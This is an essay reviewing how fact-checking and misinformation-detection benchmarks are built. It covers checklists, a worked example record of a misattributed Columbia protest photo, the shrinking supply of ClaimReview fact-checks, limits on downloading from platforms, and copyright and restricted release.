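Most of this matches the specification above, and the advice to remove duplicates and unclear claims is a useful addition. But the checklist doesn't cover the date of the evidence, so a builder could follow it and still include news reports published after the post. It also omits renewal, video and languages, although the survey criticises the concentration on English. These omissions matter more now that models can memorise old claims.

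Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues want benchmark builders to exclude pictures that are only weakly related to the claim, unless the mismatch is intentional and documented. Real misinformation often uses such pictures, so removing them would make the data tidier but less realistic. It would be better to keep them and record how each picture relates to the text.

A second checklist, for people choosing a dataset, covers missing files, leaked verdicts, imbalances, the fit between images and text, and the quality of the documentation. It is the more immediately practical of the two because a newsroom could work through most of it in an afternoon with a sample of the data.

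### One complete record

The Columbia post shows what a full entry might contain. The ratings use the VERITAS scale.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text as posted | "Columbia Univ 'smart' kids spell 'Palestine' incorrectly" |
| Self-contained claim | This photo shows a misspelled slogan that students painted at Columbia University |
| Language, platform and date | English, X, 7 May 2024 |
| Stored files | The photo, a screenshot of the post and the date of each copy |
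| Authenticity | 1 |
| Context | −1 (wrong place) |
| Truth of each statement | Misspelled: true. At Columbia: false. By students: unresolved |
| Completeness | Not rated, because the claim is already false |
| Origin of the photo | Tabaret Hall, University of Ottawa, 1–2 May 2024 |
| Evidence for the detector | The student newspaper's X post (1 May), Macklemore's video (6 May) and a copy of the university's address list from before 7 May |
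| Evidence withheld | The Community Note and the articles by PolitiFact (7 May) and Check Your Fact (10 May) |
| Reasoning | The video shows the same steps and the number 550, which is Tabaret Hall's address |
| Basis for the verdict | Two fact-checks, and a note that all six raters found helpful |
| Matching true item | The same photo with a caption naming Ottawa, marked as written for the dataset |
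| Use in testing | Only for models with a knowledge cutoff before May 2024 |
| Access | On request, with a version number and a contact for removal requests |

The VERITAS software wouldn't rate the individual statements here. Doing so takes more work, but it records that nobody knows whether a student painted the steps. A detector that confidently attributed the painting to a student in Ottawa would be wrong to do so, even if it had identified the right city.

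The matching true item allows a simple controlled test because it has the same photo and nearly the same text apart from the place. A detector that labels one version false and the other true has probably responded to the location, while one that gives both the same label has not.

If no copy of the address list survives from before 7 May 2024, an annotator could manually approve a later copy and explain in a note why it reveals nothing about the verdict.

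### The falling supply of fact-checks

A benchmark built from real, recent claims depends on a steady supply of fact-checks. Rothermel and colleagues found that the number of ClaimReview records rose until the first quarter of 2025 and has fallen since.

Two of the companies that had done most to support fact-checking reduced that support in 2025. In January, Meta announced it would end its US programme with outside fact-checkers and replace it with a system like Community Notes. In June, Google announced it would stop displaying ClaimReview fact-checks in its search results.

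The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The fall could also overstate how many fact-checks were lost. Google's decision removed one of the main reasons for adding the markup, so some organisations may still publish fact-checks without labelling them in a form that software can collect. Benchmark developers could collect these directly from fact-checkers' websites, but they would have to write and maintain software for each site.

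VERITAS could withstand some decline in the supply of reviews. Its software got 17,000 usable corrections from about 32,000 attempts, so producing 500 corrected claims a quarter takes about 940 false ones. Adding the 500 claims that stay false brings the total to 1,440 rated claims. If 36% of reviews yield a rated claim, that requires about 4,000 reviews a quarter. The average since 2016 has been about 9,700, so the supply could fall to less than half of that before the benchmark ran short.

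The loss would be uneven, though. AFP supplies almost a quarter of the claims, so if it dropped ClaimReview, the damage would be greater than if many small organisations closed. In languages with only a handful of claims per quarter, coverage could end if a single fact-checker closed.

Cuts at a platform can also change what fact-checkers look at. Facebook accounts for 38.4% of the places where the claims in VERITAS appeared, and X for 20.5%. Facebook's share has been falling while Instagram's has grown. If fact-checkers have less reason to examine posts on Facebook, Facebook's share could fall further without any change in what people post there.

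Community Notes, which X publishes in bulk, are an alternative source that doesn't depend on fact-checkers' budgets. They cover only one platform and vary in quality, so they would work better as a supplement to fact-checks than as a replacement.

### Access to platforms

A benchmark builder needs the original post as well as the fact-check, and X's fees are only one obstacle to getting it. The VERITAS software uses platforms' official interfaces where it can and ordinary web downloads elsewhere. Rothermel and colleagues list new restrictions on downloading among the main threats to the project.

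Such restrictions can bias a benchmark as well as shrink it. If a platform blocks downloads, its posts drop out of the data and the benchmark gives more weight to sites that are easier to copy. Builders can guard against this by publishing how many posts they failed to obtain from each platform.

Archives are a partial remedy. Almost 40% of the post locations identified for VERITAS also had an archived copy, but two services, Perma.cc and Archive.today, hold about 80% of those copies. Archives also tend to save images at a lower resolution, which could remove details that a detector needs.

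### Copyright, privacy and restricted release

Storing a copy of each post keeps it available after the original is deleted, but it creates legal problems. The photographer may own the copyright, and the people in the picture never agreed to be in a dataset. Someone who deletes a post may also not want a copy kept.

Geng and colleagues publish links instead of images, which leaves users dependent on the archive. They didn't anonymise anyone beyond what the fact-checkers had already done, but they promise to remove an item if the person who made the claim, anyone shown in the image or whoever wrote the fact-check asks.

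Rothermel and colleagues instead keep copies and give access only to researchers whose requests they approve. They cite copyright, deleted content and the need to prevent automated scraping. Restricting access also makes the labels less likely to end up in a model's training data, though it can't keep out the original fact-checks, which are still on the open web.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily inspect the data. Journalists and independent critics may not qualify as researchers, although they are well placed to spot wrong labels. Publishing a small sample with cleared images, and full statistics on the rest, would let them examine the format and some labels without exposing the whole collection.

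Removing claims on request can also shift the scores, as lost tweets could in FakeNewsNet. Builders should therefore number each version and recalculate earlier results on the remaining claims, which requires keeping every detector's answer to each claim, not just its overall score.
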